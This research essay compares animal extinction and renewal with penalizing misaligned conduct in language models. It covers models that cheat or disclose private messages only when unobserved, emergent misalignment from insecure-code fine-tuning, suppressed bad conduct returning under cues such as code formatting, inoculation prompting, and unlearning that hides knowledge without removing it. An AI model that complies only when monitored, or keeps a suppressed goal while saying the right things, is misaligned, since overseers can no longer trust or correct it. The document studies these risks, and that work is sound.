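Two other arguments reach a similar conclusion without relying on animals. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a powerful future model that cheats to raise its score. Its developers find out and lower the score afterwards. Cotra expects the model to learn to avoid cheating only when people might discover it later. Her argument assumes that the model understands how its developers train it, whereas a rat's lever pressing can return without any such understanding.

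Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, need fewer assumptions. They compare a penalty to a speeding fine, which makes drivers slow down near the camera. In their main example, an AI agent negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose private messages. One version of the agent never discloses them, and another does so when it helps and nobody would notice. The outcome depends on the situation:

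| Situation | What the two versions do | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Training would register a disclosure | Neither discloses anything | Favours neither |
| Training scores the deal but would miss a disclosure, and the deal can't close without one | Only the second discloses, and it closes the deal | Favours the second |
| Training doesn't score the episode | The second discloses when it pays | None |

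Training therefore never favours the version that always complies, and sometimes favours the one that doesn't. This argument concerns which behaviour training rewards, and doesn't establish what any particular network has learned. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence varies between models.

Their argument also doesn't require an old goal to survive, since an agent with no history of disclosing messages could pick up the habit from the deals in the second row. It differs from the animal account in what counts as the context. Baum and colleagues focus on whether someone would notice a violation, whereas renewal depends on how closely the test resembles the setting where suppression took place. An unfamiliar task with obvious monitoring would separate the two, because renewal predicts that the bad conduct may return there and Baum and colleagues' argument predicts that it won't.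 The predictions should be reversed for a familiar task that is obviously unmonitored.

### What stands for the room, the pellet and the shock

*A primer on operant conditioning* describes animal training in terms of a cue, an action and an outcome. For a language model, these correspond roughly to a user's request, the model's answer and the answer's score. The rest of an animal experiment is harder to match to a language model.

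| In the animal experiments | Nearest counterpart for a network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The rest of the input, such as its format, its subject or signs of a test | Request and background arrive together, and nobody knows in advance which parts the network will treat as background |
| Reward | A high score, which makes similar answers more likely | The training procedure uses the score, but the network need not receive it as input |
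| Penalty | A low score | Training usually combines it with any reward into one number |
| Delay | Further training on unrelated material | A network that nobody is training does not change |
| Reminder, such as a free pellet or an extra shock | A little renewed reward for the old conduct, or an input that resembles the original training | Renewed reward is closer to retraining than to a free pellet |

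The first mismatch may matter least, because the pigeons in the touchscreen experiment also had to learn which part of their surroundings to treat as the context.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran experiments that include most of these parts. They taught language models to follow planted hints towards wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, then suppressed the habit. One of their methods scored the true answer +1 and the hinted one −1. Afterwards they trained the models further, either on the original hint-following examples, which resembles a return to the original training, or on unrelated reasoning problems, which resembles a delay. The idea that unrelated learning can have the same effect as a delay predates this work. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites an older paper, *Unicycling Helps Your French*,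 on associations that recover when a network learns something else.

The scoring method used by He and colleagues, called GRPO, also shows where the comparison breaks down. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares their scores:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the model writes two true answers scored +1 and two hinted answers scored −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the developer only withholds the reward from hinted answers, the scores are 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Withholding a reward and adding a penalty therefore have the same effect under this rule, although rats' brains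 handle extinction and punishment in partly different ways.

Free pellets have no counterpart either. If all four answers earn +1 whatever they contain, every score equals the average and the scores don't change the network. The same happens when the model has stopped giving hinted answers and all four are correct. Training in that setting then no longer penalizes any remaining tendency to follow hints. Similarly, in the Rescorla-Wagner model, a tone keeps part of its strength once the room's inhibition has cancelled the rat's expectation of shock.

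### What the comparison predicts

Suppose a model learned to flatter people while commenting on their essays, because flattery scored well there. Its developers later penalized flattery in answers to medical questions until it stopped. If a penalized proxy behaves like a suppressed response in an animal, five things should follow:

1. The model should flatter people about their essays again, even while its medical answers stay honest. This corresponds to ABA renewal.
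2. Flattery should also appear on a new subject, such as investment advice, but usually less strongly. This corresponds to ABC renewal.
3. A little renewed reward for flattery should bring back more of it than the same reward would produce in a model that had never learned to flatter.
4. With continued reward, the model should relearn flattery faster than it first learned it.
5. Penalizing flattery on many subjects should protect new subjects better than it protects essays.

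All of these need a comparison with a similar model that was never rewarded for flattery, because language models first learn to predict text written by people and could pick up some flattery from that alone.

The third prediction is narrow. Extra shocks usually revived a rat's fear only in the room where the rat received them, so rewarding a network again for flattering comments on essays would not necessarily bring flattery back in its medical answers. The prediction is also hard to separate from the fourth, because a network learns from renewed reward only through more training.

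Some evidence already suggests that relearning would be fast. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that a model that seemed to lose one task while learning another could recover nearly all of its performance on the first, although a penalty had not caused the loss. But slow relearning would not show that a penalty had erased the proxy. Punished rats may have relearned slowly just because they rarely touched the lever. Similarly, a model that never writes a flattering answer can't earn a reward for one. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving the model flattering answers to imitate.

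The fifth prediction is the most distinctive because it comes from the mice that underwent extinction in several rooms and conflicts with the simple Rescorla-Wagner model. If a network became honest about essays after penalties were applied widely, it would behave more like the Rescorla-Wagner model than like the mice.

Cotra also doubts that wide penalties are enough, as do Baum and colleagues, for different reasons. Cotra accepts that a model might behave better if its developers often set traps for it, since it could not always recognize them. But a model that finds a security flaw its developers don't know about can be fairly sure that they didn't plant it. Baum and colleagues argue that each new kind of penalty extends the area where someone notices violations but leaves the rest untested. Neither argument singles out the original setting as the hardest to protect.

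### Reasons why a network might differ

The weights of a released model are usually fixed, so nothing in it can fade. Quirk's rats recovered their fear over ten days in their home cages, but a model left on a server for ten days gives the same range of answers to the same input. If spontaneous recovery happens because inhibition fades, an idle model can't show it. Recovery may still be possible on Bouton's account, which treats time as part of the context. Over a year of use, a model's inputs will include dates, events and kinds of request that were absent when its developers penalized it, and its behaviour could change as a result.

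A more basic objection is that penalties might work on networks. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the score, so it can change the weights that produce flattery, which no experimenter can do by shocking a rat. The neuroscientist's post suggests that developers could target this change better if, after penalizing a bad answer, they returned the model to the point just before it went wrong and rewarded a better continuation. He and his colleagues developed a related method that makes the model continue from partly written bad answers.

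However, changing the responsible weights doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is gone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is a form of gradient descent, applied to a simple network with one weight for each cue. In the earlier example, extinction in room B removed only half of the tone's strength, because the rest of the correction went to the room's weight. The result for a larger network may similarly depend on whether its input distinguishes the penalized setting from others. If it does, part of the correction can attach to the distinguishing feature and disappear when that feature is absent.

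Research on unlearning, which tries to make language models forget chosen material, suggests that training can suppress knowledge without removing it. One common method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that this doesn't remove the knowledge, and that the model learns to treat the topic as a signal to suppress its output. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* suggests that removal is difficult because the same weights support many behaviours. But shared weights could also help a penalty spread. According to the survey, a model trained to forget about theft may also forget about bomb-making, so a penalty in one setting might carry over to others better than extinction does in rats.

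Developers may also penalize a model in the same kind of conversation where it earned the reward. That corresponds to the AAB design, in which renewal is weakest in animals and sometimes absent. He and colleagues did this with the hint-following models, suppressing the habit using questions with the same kinds of hint. Their other models had learned from examples of insecure code and then gave harmful answers to many kinds of ordinary questions. No single cue set off the behaviour, so the researchers used general safety examples to suppress it, which is closer to extinction in a second room. Developers who don't know which rewards taught a model its proxy are probably in a similar position.

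The comparison is also loose because a goal can produce many different responses. A rat's lever press is one action, and the experiments with two responses and two rooms showed that its suppression can be specific to that action. A model that aims to please can praise an essay, agree with a mistake or leave out bad news. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes forgetting as superficial when it suppresses one wording of an unwanted answer but leaves others with the same meaning intact. In its experiments with a small language model, the order of earlier training affected how far the suppression spread.

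To demonstrate renewal, developers would need to show that the penalized kind of answer had returned. If they penalize open praise and the model starts leaving out bad news instead, this isn't renewal, because nothing had suppressed that response. The model's goal could be intact in either case. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a worst case in which reward and punishment leave a model's earlier goals unchanged and teach it only to say the right things.

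Cotra warns more generally about evidence from simpler minds. She imagines aliens who know that a human spaceship is coming and experiment on mice to find out whether humans will conquer them. She was writing about using the models of 2022 to predict much more powerful ones, and was more hopeful about that research than about the aliens' experiments. Her warning applies at least as well to predicting the behaviour of language models from experiments on rats.

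Finally, animals may relapse for reasons that networks don't share. Anselme and Güntürkün explain relapse by the foraging history of animals' ancestors, which no network has. If that history is necessary, penalized networks have no particular reason to relapse. But in the Rescorla-Wagner and latent-cause models, a suppressed response returns because of how the learner handles its errors, whatever its ancestry. Renewal in a network would show that relapse doesn't require an evolutionary history, though foraging could still explain why animals relapse as readily as they do.

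## Small networks put through the animal experiments

Researchers can test some of these predictions on networks small enough to inspect completely. They choose every input the network receives, change one feature of the set-up and examine the weights afterwards. In such experiments, suppressed or forgotten responses return under some conditions, much as they do in animals, and disappear under others.

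### A maze with red and white light

In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) copied André and Manahan-Vaughan's ABA renewal experiment with rats in a T-shaped maze. The rats' response was to run to the end of one arm for food.

In the copy, a simulated robot with a camera took the rat's place. It started at the foot of the T and moved between seven fixed points. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 1 for reaching the end of either arm. During 300 training trials, reaching the end of the left arm earned it 10 extra points. The extra points then stopped for 300 trials of extinction and 300 trials of testing. The maze and the laboratory visible around it stayed the same throughout, and only the light changed, from red in training to white in extinction and back to red for the test.

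The robot learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each possible move from each position. After every move, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Here Q(S, A) is the estimated value of move A in situation S, R is the reward, and max Q(S′, a) is the value of the best move available in the next situation. The learning rate is α, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The square brackets contain a prediction error, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A neural network with four hidden layers estimated these values from a camera image 30 pixels wide. It received no label for the phase of the experiment and no indication that the light was important. Three moves in ten were random, so the robot kept trying alternatives.

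After each step, the program stored a record of what the agent (a simulated robot) had seen, done and earned. It then trained the network on a random sample of the stored records, a standard technique called experience replay. The idea came from the hippocampus, where cells repeat the activity of an earlier experience while an animal rests. Some agents could store 5,000 records and others only 150, with the oldest dropping out first. A trial takes several steps, so 150 records cover a few dozen trials at most, and the agents with the smaller memory lost every record of their training early in extinction. Walther and colleagues meant the small memory to imitate a damaged hippocampus.

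Both kinds of agent learned to turn left equally well, and both kept doing so at first under the white light. The agents with small memories then stopped turning left sooner. The researchers measured renewal when the red light returned by dividing the number of left turns early in the test by the number late in extinction, then subtracting 1. A score of 0 means no renewal.

| Subjects | Renewal score |
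|---|---|
| Agents with 5,000 records | 0.59 |
| Agents with 150 records | −0.14 |
| Untreated rats | 1.08 |
| Rats given a drug that alters learning in the hippocampus | 0.45 |

The agents with large memories turned left 59 percent more often after the light changed back, even though the left arm no longer gave extra reward. The agents' results match the rats' only loosely, because the small memory abolished renewal in the agents, while the drug only weakened it in the rats.

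A second maze tested avoidance. The robot had to reach a goal without crossing a zone where it lost 20 points. When the zone became harmless under white light, the robot learned to take the short cut through it, but it avoided the zone again under red light. Agents with small memories did not show this renewal, which grew steadily with the size of the memory and became reliable above about 4,000 records. Agents that made few random moves also showed almost no renewal, because they kept to their old route throughout extinction and so had no suppressed response to return.

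Walther and colleagues also found ABC renewal in the T-maze when they tested the agents under two new colours of light. It was weaker than ABA renewal, and weaker still under the colour less like the training light, as they had expected. But both new colours contained some red, so the agents may have turned left because the light resembled the training light. Leaving the white light might not have been enough by itself.

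### Why replay preserves the old response

During extinction, an agent with a large memory trains on a mixture of records from the white-lit maze, where the left arm earns 1 point, and the red-lit maze, where it earns 11. One network has to predict both rewards from images that differ only in colouring, so training strengthens whatever helps it tell the colours apart.

An agent with a small memory soon trains only on records from the white-lit maze. It can fit all of them by lowering the value of turning left everywhere, and it has no old records to raise that value again for the red light. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training overwrites what a network learned before.

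Walther and colleagues checked this explanation by showing the network 1,000 images from each maze after each phase and measuring how far apart its responses to the two colours were in every layer. The raw images always differed, but by the end of training the difference had faded in the deeper layers, which explains why agents at first treated the white-lit maze like the red one. After extinction, the third and fourth layers separated the two mazes more sharply than the images themselves did. The separation shrank again during the test, when turning left no longer earned extra reward under red light either. In agents with small memories, the deeper layers never separated the mazes.

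The Rescorla-Wagner model can produce renewal without replay because it treats the room as a separate cue from the start. The maze network had to learn an equivalent cue. When extinction began, colour had little effect on the network's deeper layers, and most of the correction applied to features that the two mazes shared.

The account fits animals less well. If the hippocampus matters because it replays old experiences during extinction, damaging it afterwards should not affect renewal. But several experiments found that damaging it after extinction reduced renewal, as did silencing it just before the test. Walther and colleagues suggest that some of these treatments interrupted replay that continues after the extinction session. Replay could explain how an animal comes to distinguish two contexts, but this evidence suggests that the hippocampus also plays a role when the response returns.

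### Renewal and the network's map of the maze

In *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, Kappel and Cheng (2025) repeated the experiment in a more detailed maze with 238 positions. The light was white in training and blue in extinction. Some agents replayed everything they had experienced, while others trained only on their last five trials. Again, only the agents with full replay showed renewal. Even these agents showed none when the light stayed white throughout, so the start of a new phase was not enough to bring the response back.

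Kappel and Cheng then examined how the network represented place. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular place. The pattern of firing can change completely when the rat enters another room, which neuroscientists call global remapping. Many units in the network also responded to particular places. Of the units that did so under at least one light, only about 6 percent did so under both. The pattern under blue light had little in common with the one from training, and the training pattern returned with the white light. In the deeper layers, the same units represented both the place and the light, and the researchers found none that signalled the light alone.

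They also varied the extinction light in steps from white (0) to pure blue (1). Above about 0.4, the network formed distinct maps for the two lights, and the old response returned. But it also returned at much lower settings, where the maps overlapped heavily. Agents without replay formed partly different maps under pure blue light but showed no renewal.

Sharper remapping therefore usually accompanies renewal, but by this measure it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Kappel and Cheng suspect that the measure is misleading where renewal occurred without sharper remapping. At a setting of 0.1, most units hardly changed between lights, but a few changed a great deal and may have been enough to control the behaviour. The title of their paper calls remapping "the mechanism" for renewal, which goes further than the evidence, because they changed the light and the replay but never changed the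 map directly to test whether behaviour changed with it.

In both studies, the old response survived extinction if the agent kept training on old experiences while it learned that they no longer applied. This method, called replay, is commonly used to prevent forgetting. Fine-tuning a network without its original training data is in this respect closer to the experiments with small memories, which suggests that a penalty might overwrite more than extinction does in a healthy rat.

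*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* complicates that suggestion by describing conditions under which a network recovers old facts without replay. Fine-tuning first shifts all the network's answers towards the new facts, which hides the old ones. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift disappears and the old facts become available again. The maze experiments could also have missed some original learning that survived, because they tested only whether the response returned with the light, not how quickly agents with small memories relearned it.

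*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) goes further and argues that the original learning always remains in the weights. In its simulation, a simple network learned to classify images of handwritten digits, then lost that ability when it was trained on images of clothing. Its final weights are the sum of its starting weights and every change made in training, so the changes from the digit training are still in that sum. The paper calls them "silent" memories. The arithmetic is correct, but later changes can cancel earlier ones, as in 5 − 5. An experimenter would still need to show that a silent memory can affect behaviour, for example by making the network relearn the digits faster.

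### Relearning part of a forgotten set

In 2001, James Stone and two colleagues taught people the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard. After the participants had partly forgotten them, relearning some positions also improved their memory for the others. Stone and Jupp proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) that simple networks can show the same effect. They then proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008) that relearning some items can instead worsen a network's memory for the others, depending on how the forgetting happened.

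A network with two inputs and two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to illustrate their argument. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Each pair of weights is a point on a plane, with *a* on the horizontal axis and *b* on the vertical. An association links a pair of inputs to a target output, and the network gets it right at every point along a line. Two associations give two lines, and the network gets both right only where the lines cross.

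In an invented example, the network will relearn one association and neglect the other:

- The relearned association has inputs 1 and 0 and a target of 1. It is correct whenever *a* = 1, which is a vertical line.
- The neglected association has inputs 0.6 and 0.8 and a target of 1. It is correct whenever 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* = 1, which is a sloping line.

The lines cross at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Forgetting moves the weights away from this point. Relearning then moves them to the nearest point on the vertical line, so *a* returns to 1 and *b* stays where it is.

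Suppose first that the weights drift at random, *a* by 0.3 and *b* by 0.4. The output for the neglected association is wrong by 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. Relearning corrects *a*, which removes the 0.18 and leaves an error of 0.32. If *a* had drifted by −0.3 instead, the two parts would have partly cancelled, leaving an error of 0.14, and relearning would have raised it to 0.32. The two cases are equally likely under random drift. Stone and Jupp measure squared error, which relearning reduces on average.

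Now suppose both weights decay to half their size. The neglected output falls from 1 to 0.5. Relearning returns *a* from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and brings the output to 0.8, closer to the target. But the neglected association could just as well have had a target of −1. Then *b* would have started at −2, and the output after the decay would be −0.5. Relearning would again add 0.3, moving the output to −0.2, further from the target.

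| Forgetting in the invented example | Squared error before relearning | Squared error after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: *a* by +0.3, *b* by +0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Drift: *a* by −0.3, *b* by +0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Average for drift** | **0.13** | **0.10** |
| Decay by half, target +1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Decay by half, target −1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| **Average for decay** | **0.25** | **0.34** |

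With drift, the errors in the two weights are unrelated, so correcting one of them removes part of the total error on average. With decay, the errors are related, because both weights shrink together and the network had set *b* to make up the difference between *a*'s contribution and the target. These errors tend to offset each other, and restoring only one weight removes that offset.

Both effects depend on overlap between the inputs. Stone (2007), in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, notes that the two lines must not be at right angles. If they were, relearning one association would have no effect on the other.

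Stone and Jupp simulated networks with 100 weights, which learned two sets of 50 associations. After drift, relearning one set removed about half the error on the other. After decay, relearning one set increased the error on the other, and the damage grew with the square of the proportion of weight lost. The probability that relearning helps after drift is 0.68 in a network with two weights, averaged over possible pairs of associations, and approaches 1 as networks grow. *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* (Jupp and Stone, 2008) shows that, for two sets of 50, the chance of harm after drift is no more than 8 percent and the chance of benefit after decay is no more than about 27 percent.

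These results concern forgetting, and a penalty changes weights in a more specific way than shifting them at random or shrinking them all. However, extinguishing both associations in the two-weight example would have the same result as complete decay, because training both outputs to zero requires both weights to be zero. Relearning one association from there would, on average, make the other worse.

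That average may not apply to a proxy goal, because Stone and Jupp assume that targets are equally likely to be positive or negative, and responses that serve a single goal probably have more in common. When both targets in the example were +1, relearning one association improved the other even after decay. This is ordinary generalization between similar tasks, which Stone and Jupp distinguish from free-lunch learning. The improvement would not show that a memory had survived, because a network that had never learned either association would also start from zero and improve by the same amount. The flattery predictions need a comparison model for the same reason.

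In this second case, whether a response returns depends on the weights' values after forgetting and on how the relearned associations relate to the others. The proofs apply to linear networks, which only multiply and add. Stone and Jupp caution that some nonlinear networks may behave differently.

### Extinction within a single input

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a series of small pieces called tokens and use attention to look up information from earlier in the text. The standard version, softmax attention, compares the current token with every earlier one and takes a weighted average of what they contain. Linear attention instead keeps a memory, a table of numbers that the model updates as each token arrives. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) showed that several versions of this update are identical to established models of animal learning.

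Each token supplies a key, which acts as the signal, and a value, which acts as the outcome. If *S* is the memory, *k* the key (written as a row of numbers) and *v* the value, one version of linear attention uses the delta rule:

S ← S + β k<sup>T</sup>(v − kS)

The term *kS* is the memory's prediction from the key, so the brackets contain a prediction error, and β is the learning rate. This is Rescorla and Wagner's rule applied to an outcome with several parts. A simpler version, the Hebbian rule, adds *k*<sup>T</sup>*v* regardless of the prediction. A third version also shrinks the memory slightly before each addition.

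To simulate extinction, Qiao paired a cue with an outcome several times and then presented the cue with an outcome of zero. He did this first with the bare update rules, and then with small models he had trained on general association tasks but never on extinction. With the bare rules, he also measured savings by pairing the cue with its outcome once more after extinction and comparing the response with the response to a new cue after a single pairing.

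| Update rule | Response lost in extinction, bare rule | Response lost in extinction, trained one-layer models | Response after one further pairing, compared with a new cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 97% | 96% | 1.06 times |
| Hebbian | 0% | 0% | 11.04 times |
| Hebbian with shrinking | 18% | 1% | 8.16 times |

Under the delta rule, almost nothing remained to speed up relearning. At Qiao's learning rate of 0.3, one pairing takes a new cue from 0 to 0.3. The extinguished cue had a strength of slightly under 0.03, so the same pairing took it to about 0.32. Extinction had removed little or nothing under the other two rules, so their large ratios are not evidence of a suppressed memory. The Hebbian rule cannot extinguish a response, because an outcome of zero adds zero to the memory.

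Qiao also proved that an extinguished response cannot recover with time under any of the three rules if there is a single memory and the cues that arrive after extinction share no features with the extinguished one. Each update then changes only parts of the memory that the extinguished cue doesn't use. The response stays the same under the delta and Hebbian rules and keeps shrinking under the third.

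The proof does not cover overlapping cues or models with several layers, so Qiao tested those separately. At first, two-layer models with the delta rule seemed to recover 8 percent of the lost response. This apparent recovery almost vanished when he compared the response with the response to a completely new cue and tested at a position within the range used in training. Across 60 trained models in 20 settings, the largest average rise was 0.29 percent.

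These results differ from the earlier worked example, in which the Rescorla-Wagner rule left half of a tone's strength intact, because Qiao's keys represented only the cue, so the whole correction fell on it. If the keys also represented the background, part of the cue's strength would survive. Keys in a model with several layers could well carry such information, because earlier layers mix in what came before. So in linear attention with the delta rule, whether extinction erases a learned response or allows it to return depends mainly on whether the memory stores the cue separately from its surroundings. Qiao tested for recovery after a delay but not after a change of background.

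All this concerns associations that a model forms while reading one input. The weights that turn tokens into keys and values stay fixed, and Qiao states that the correspondence doesn't apply to the slower training that sets them. A penalty during fine-tuning changes those weights, so the lack of recovery here isn't evidence either way about whether a penalized proxy would return.

Softmax attention also has no exact counterpart among the learning models Qiao considered. It lost 50 percent of the response in the simple calculation, but only because its average included equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded trials. Even for linear attention, an effect that is exact for a learning rule can be weak in a trained model. Blocking, in which a known signal prevents learning about a new one, scored 0.94 out of 1 with the delta rule alone but only 0.08 in trained one-layer models. All the models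 had one or two layers and worked on artificial tasks.

Savings do appear in networks that learn by changing their weights. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, report faster relearning in a model of brain cells that also shows extinction. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested speech models that had switched from one language to another, like children adopted abroad. When retrained on their first language, these models learned it faster than models without that history. The researchers exchanged groups of layers between models and concluded that the advantage depended heavily on the earliest layers, which process sound before the network has sorted it into the basic units of speech. Nobody had penalized the first language in these models, but the result shows that a network can lose an ability and still keep some of what it needs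 to relearn it.

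## Language models: suppressed conduct returns with cues from training

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad conduct from narrow training to unrelated subjects. For example, a language model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Further training on harmless conversations usually stops this, at least in standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bad conduct returns when a question resembles the original training data. One of their experiments closely follows the ABA design.

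### Insecure code, then harmless chat

In that experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code for users who had not asked for insecure code. They then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 ordinary chat requests with helpful, harmless answers. Finally, they asked the model eight open-ended questions 100 times each, including how to make money quickly and what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model scored the answers for alignment, and coherent answers with very low scores counted as misaligned.

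Each question came in two versions, one plain and one with an extra instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, a format that programmers use for text. This code-like format was the cue. In terms of the animal experiments, code was room A, chat was room B, and adding the format was like returning the animal to room A.

After 10,000 chat examples, almost none of the answers to the plain questions were misaligned, but 0.41 percent of the answers with the cue were. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the cue, so this is a return of the suppressed conduct, though a small one. Three training runs would give 2,400 answers to each version of the questions, so 0.41 percent is about ten answers.

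GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions but gave some with the cue. The same was broadly true of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, even after training on about 43,000 chat examples. Results were similar with a different set of harmless chats and with other cues, such as a note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer.

It is less certain that the cue undid the suppression, because code-like questions produced more misaligned answers from GPT-4o from the start. In earlier work that Dubiński and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on insecure code alone produced misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent when the question evoked coding. If the chat training cut both rates by the same factor of 160, they would fall to about 0.13 and 0.41 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the actual results with such small counts. The suppression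 would then have carried over fully from chat to code, and the cue would only have revealed the earlier difference in rates. This calculation is rough because the earlier tests were not identical. Bouton and King avoided the problem because their rats feared the tone equally in both rooms when extinction began.

Either way, the chat training carried over to the code-like setting far better than extinction in room B carried over to room A in those rats. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that a second round of fine-tuning on good examples left little misalignment in most cases, whatever had caused it. But its tests used broad questions, and GPT-4o also appeared almost free of misalignment on those. The chat training also differed from both extinction and punishment because it had the model copy good answers, without withholding a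 reward from bad answers or penalizing them.

### Why mixed training has a larger effect

Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger effect when they mixed the insecure code and the harmless chats in one training set. With 20 percent insecure code, 22.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when the cue was present. Without the cue, the rates were at most 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data.

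An animal experimenter would call this discrimination training. Suppose a rat alternates between two rooms from the start, and a tone is followed by shock in room A but never in room B. The rat learns to fear the tone only in A. Its fear there doesn't count as a return, because the shocks in A never stopped. Likewise, the model trained on the mixed set kept learning bad conduct from the code examples until the end, while it learned good conduct from the chats, and the format distinguished the two. The cue therefore brought out conduct that the model was still learning. In the sequential experiment, the code examples ended before the chats began, just as shocks end before extinction. The T-maze robots that replayed old records were closer to the mixed training in this respect.

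The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues made a set of recipes in which only dishes with fish or seafood could contain poison. After training on a mix with 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

If a model has learned to associate a certain background with bad answers, harmless examples with the same background should stop that background from prompting bad answers. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in *ContextLift* by fine-tuning the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, with one harmless example for every five bad ones. In some versions, half of the harmless examples included a background sentence about the user's situation, taken from either everyday conversations or the bad-advice data. The sentence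 was unrelated to the request, and the answer stayed good. The table shows how often the model later gave misaligned answers to general questions that included a new background sentence on the subject of the bad advice.

| Harmless examples in the mix | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
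| Half with a sentence from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating harmless examples without such a sentence did not help, so the improvement came from the sentence. The models still gave bad advice on the original subject more than 90 percent of the time when asked, and their training had never discouraged them from doing so.

Even sentences from everyday chat reduced the effect of the legal or medical cue by more than 60 percent. In the mice, by contrast, extinction in several rooms did not change fear in the original room. But these models learned good and bad conduct together, so the result doesn't show that varied penalties would suppress an established habit in its original setting.

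### Bad examples presented as acceptable

Developers can also try to stop bad conduct from spreading by making it look acceptable in the training data. In one existing dataset, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on it had seemed well behaved. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 with plain questions, but when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version of the questions. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, with 0.3 percent of its answers misaligned.

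A related method, inoculation prompting, trains the model with a fixed instruction that explains the bad conduct. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under the instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. It later behaved well without any instruction, but it gave misaligned answers when instructed to be honest or truth-seeking, which ordinary GPT-4.1 did not. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. An instruction never to adopt one could then bring the persona back. The effect of inoculation instructions weakened but did not disappear when models learned from answers they had written themselves, or from answers that included reasoning.

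All of these experiments were small and artificial. The models learned by copying a few thousand examples, whereas developers also train models with rewards. The researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data, but a developer who doesn't know what caused a model's bad conduct would have to guess.

Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about how long suppression lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice seemed to have no effect, as if the realignment were permanent. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the realigned model became misaligned again.

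The results also depend on the measure, as they do for fear in people. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code realigned a model within 35 steps on the main measure, while some other measures took much longer to improve.

### How fast models relearn

A penalized model should also relearn its old behaviour faster than it first learned it. Rats do this after extinction, though they may not after punishment. Most of the evidence on relearning in language models concerns knowledge and skills that researchers have tried to remove.

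In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) compared models that had lost a skill with models that had never learned it, which is the most important comparison. They trained small models on chess games written as text. Some models were never trained directly on responses to check. Those moves stayed in the games, but the researchers excluded the models' predictions of them from the training loss. Other models learned the skill and then lost it, either because the researchers stopped training them on those moves or because they used unlearning methods. The researchers then trained all the models on responses to check.

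The never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as much text as models that once had the skill, even though both started from the same performance and the same general ability at chess. For a rule about writing molecules as strings of characters, they needed 4 to 11 times as much. For subject–verb agreement in English, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much, so earlier learning gave little or no advantage, even though unlearning had left more of that skill in place.

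A new network would have been a misleading comparison. Starting from their most advanced stage, the chess models that were never taught the skill needed at most 7.5 percent of the text that a new network needed to reach the same level. They would therefore seem to show at least thirteenfold savings, although most of that advantage comes from knowing chess in general.

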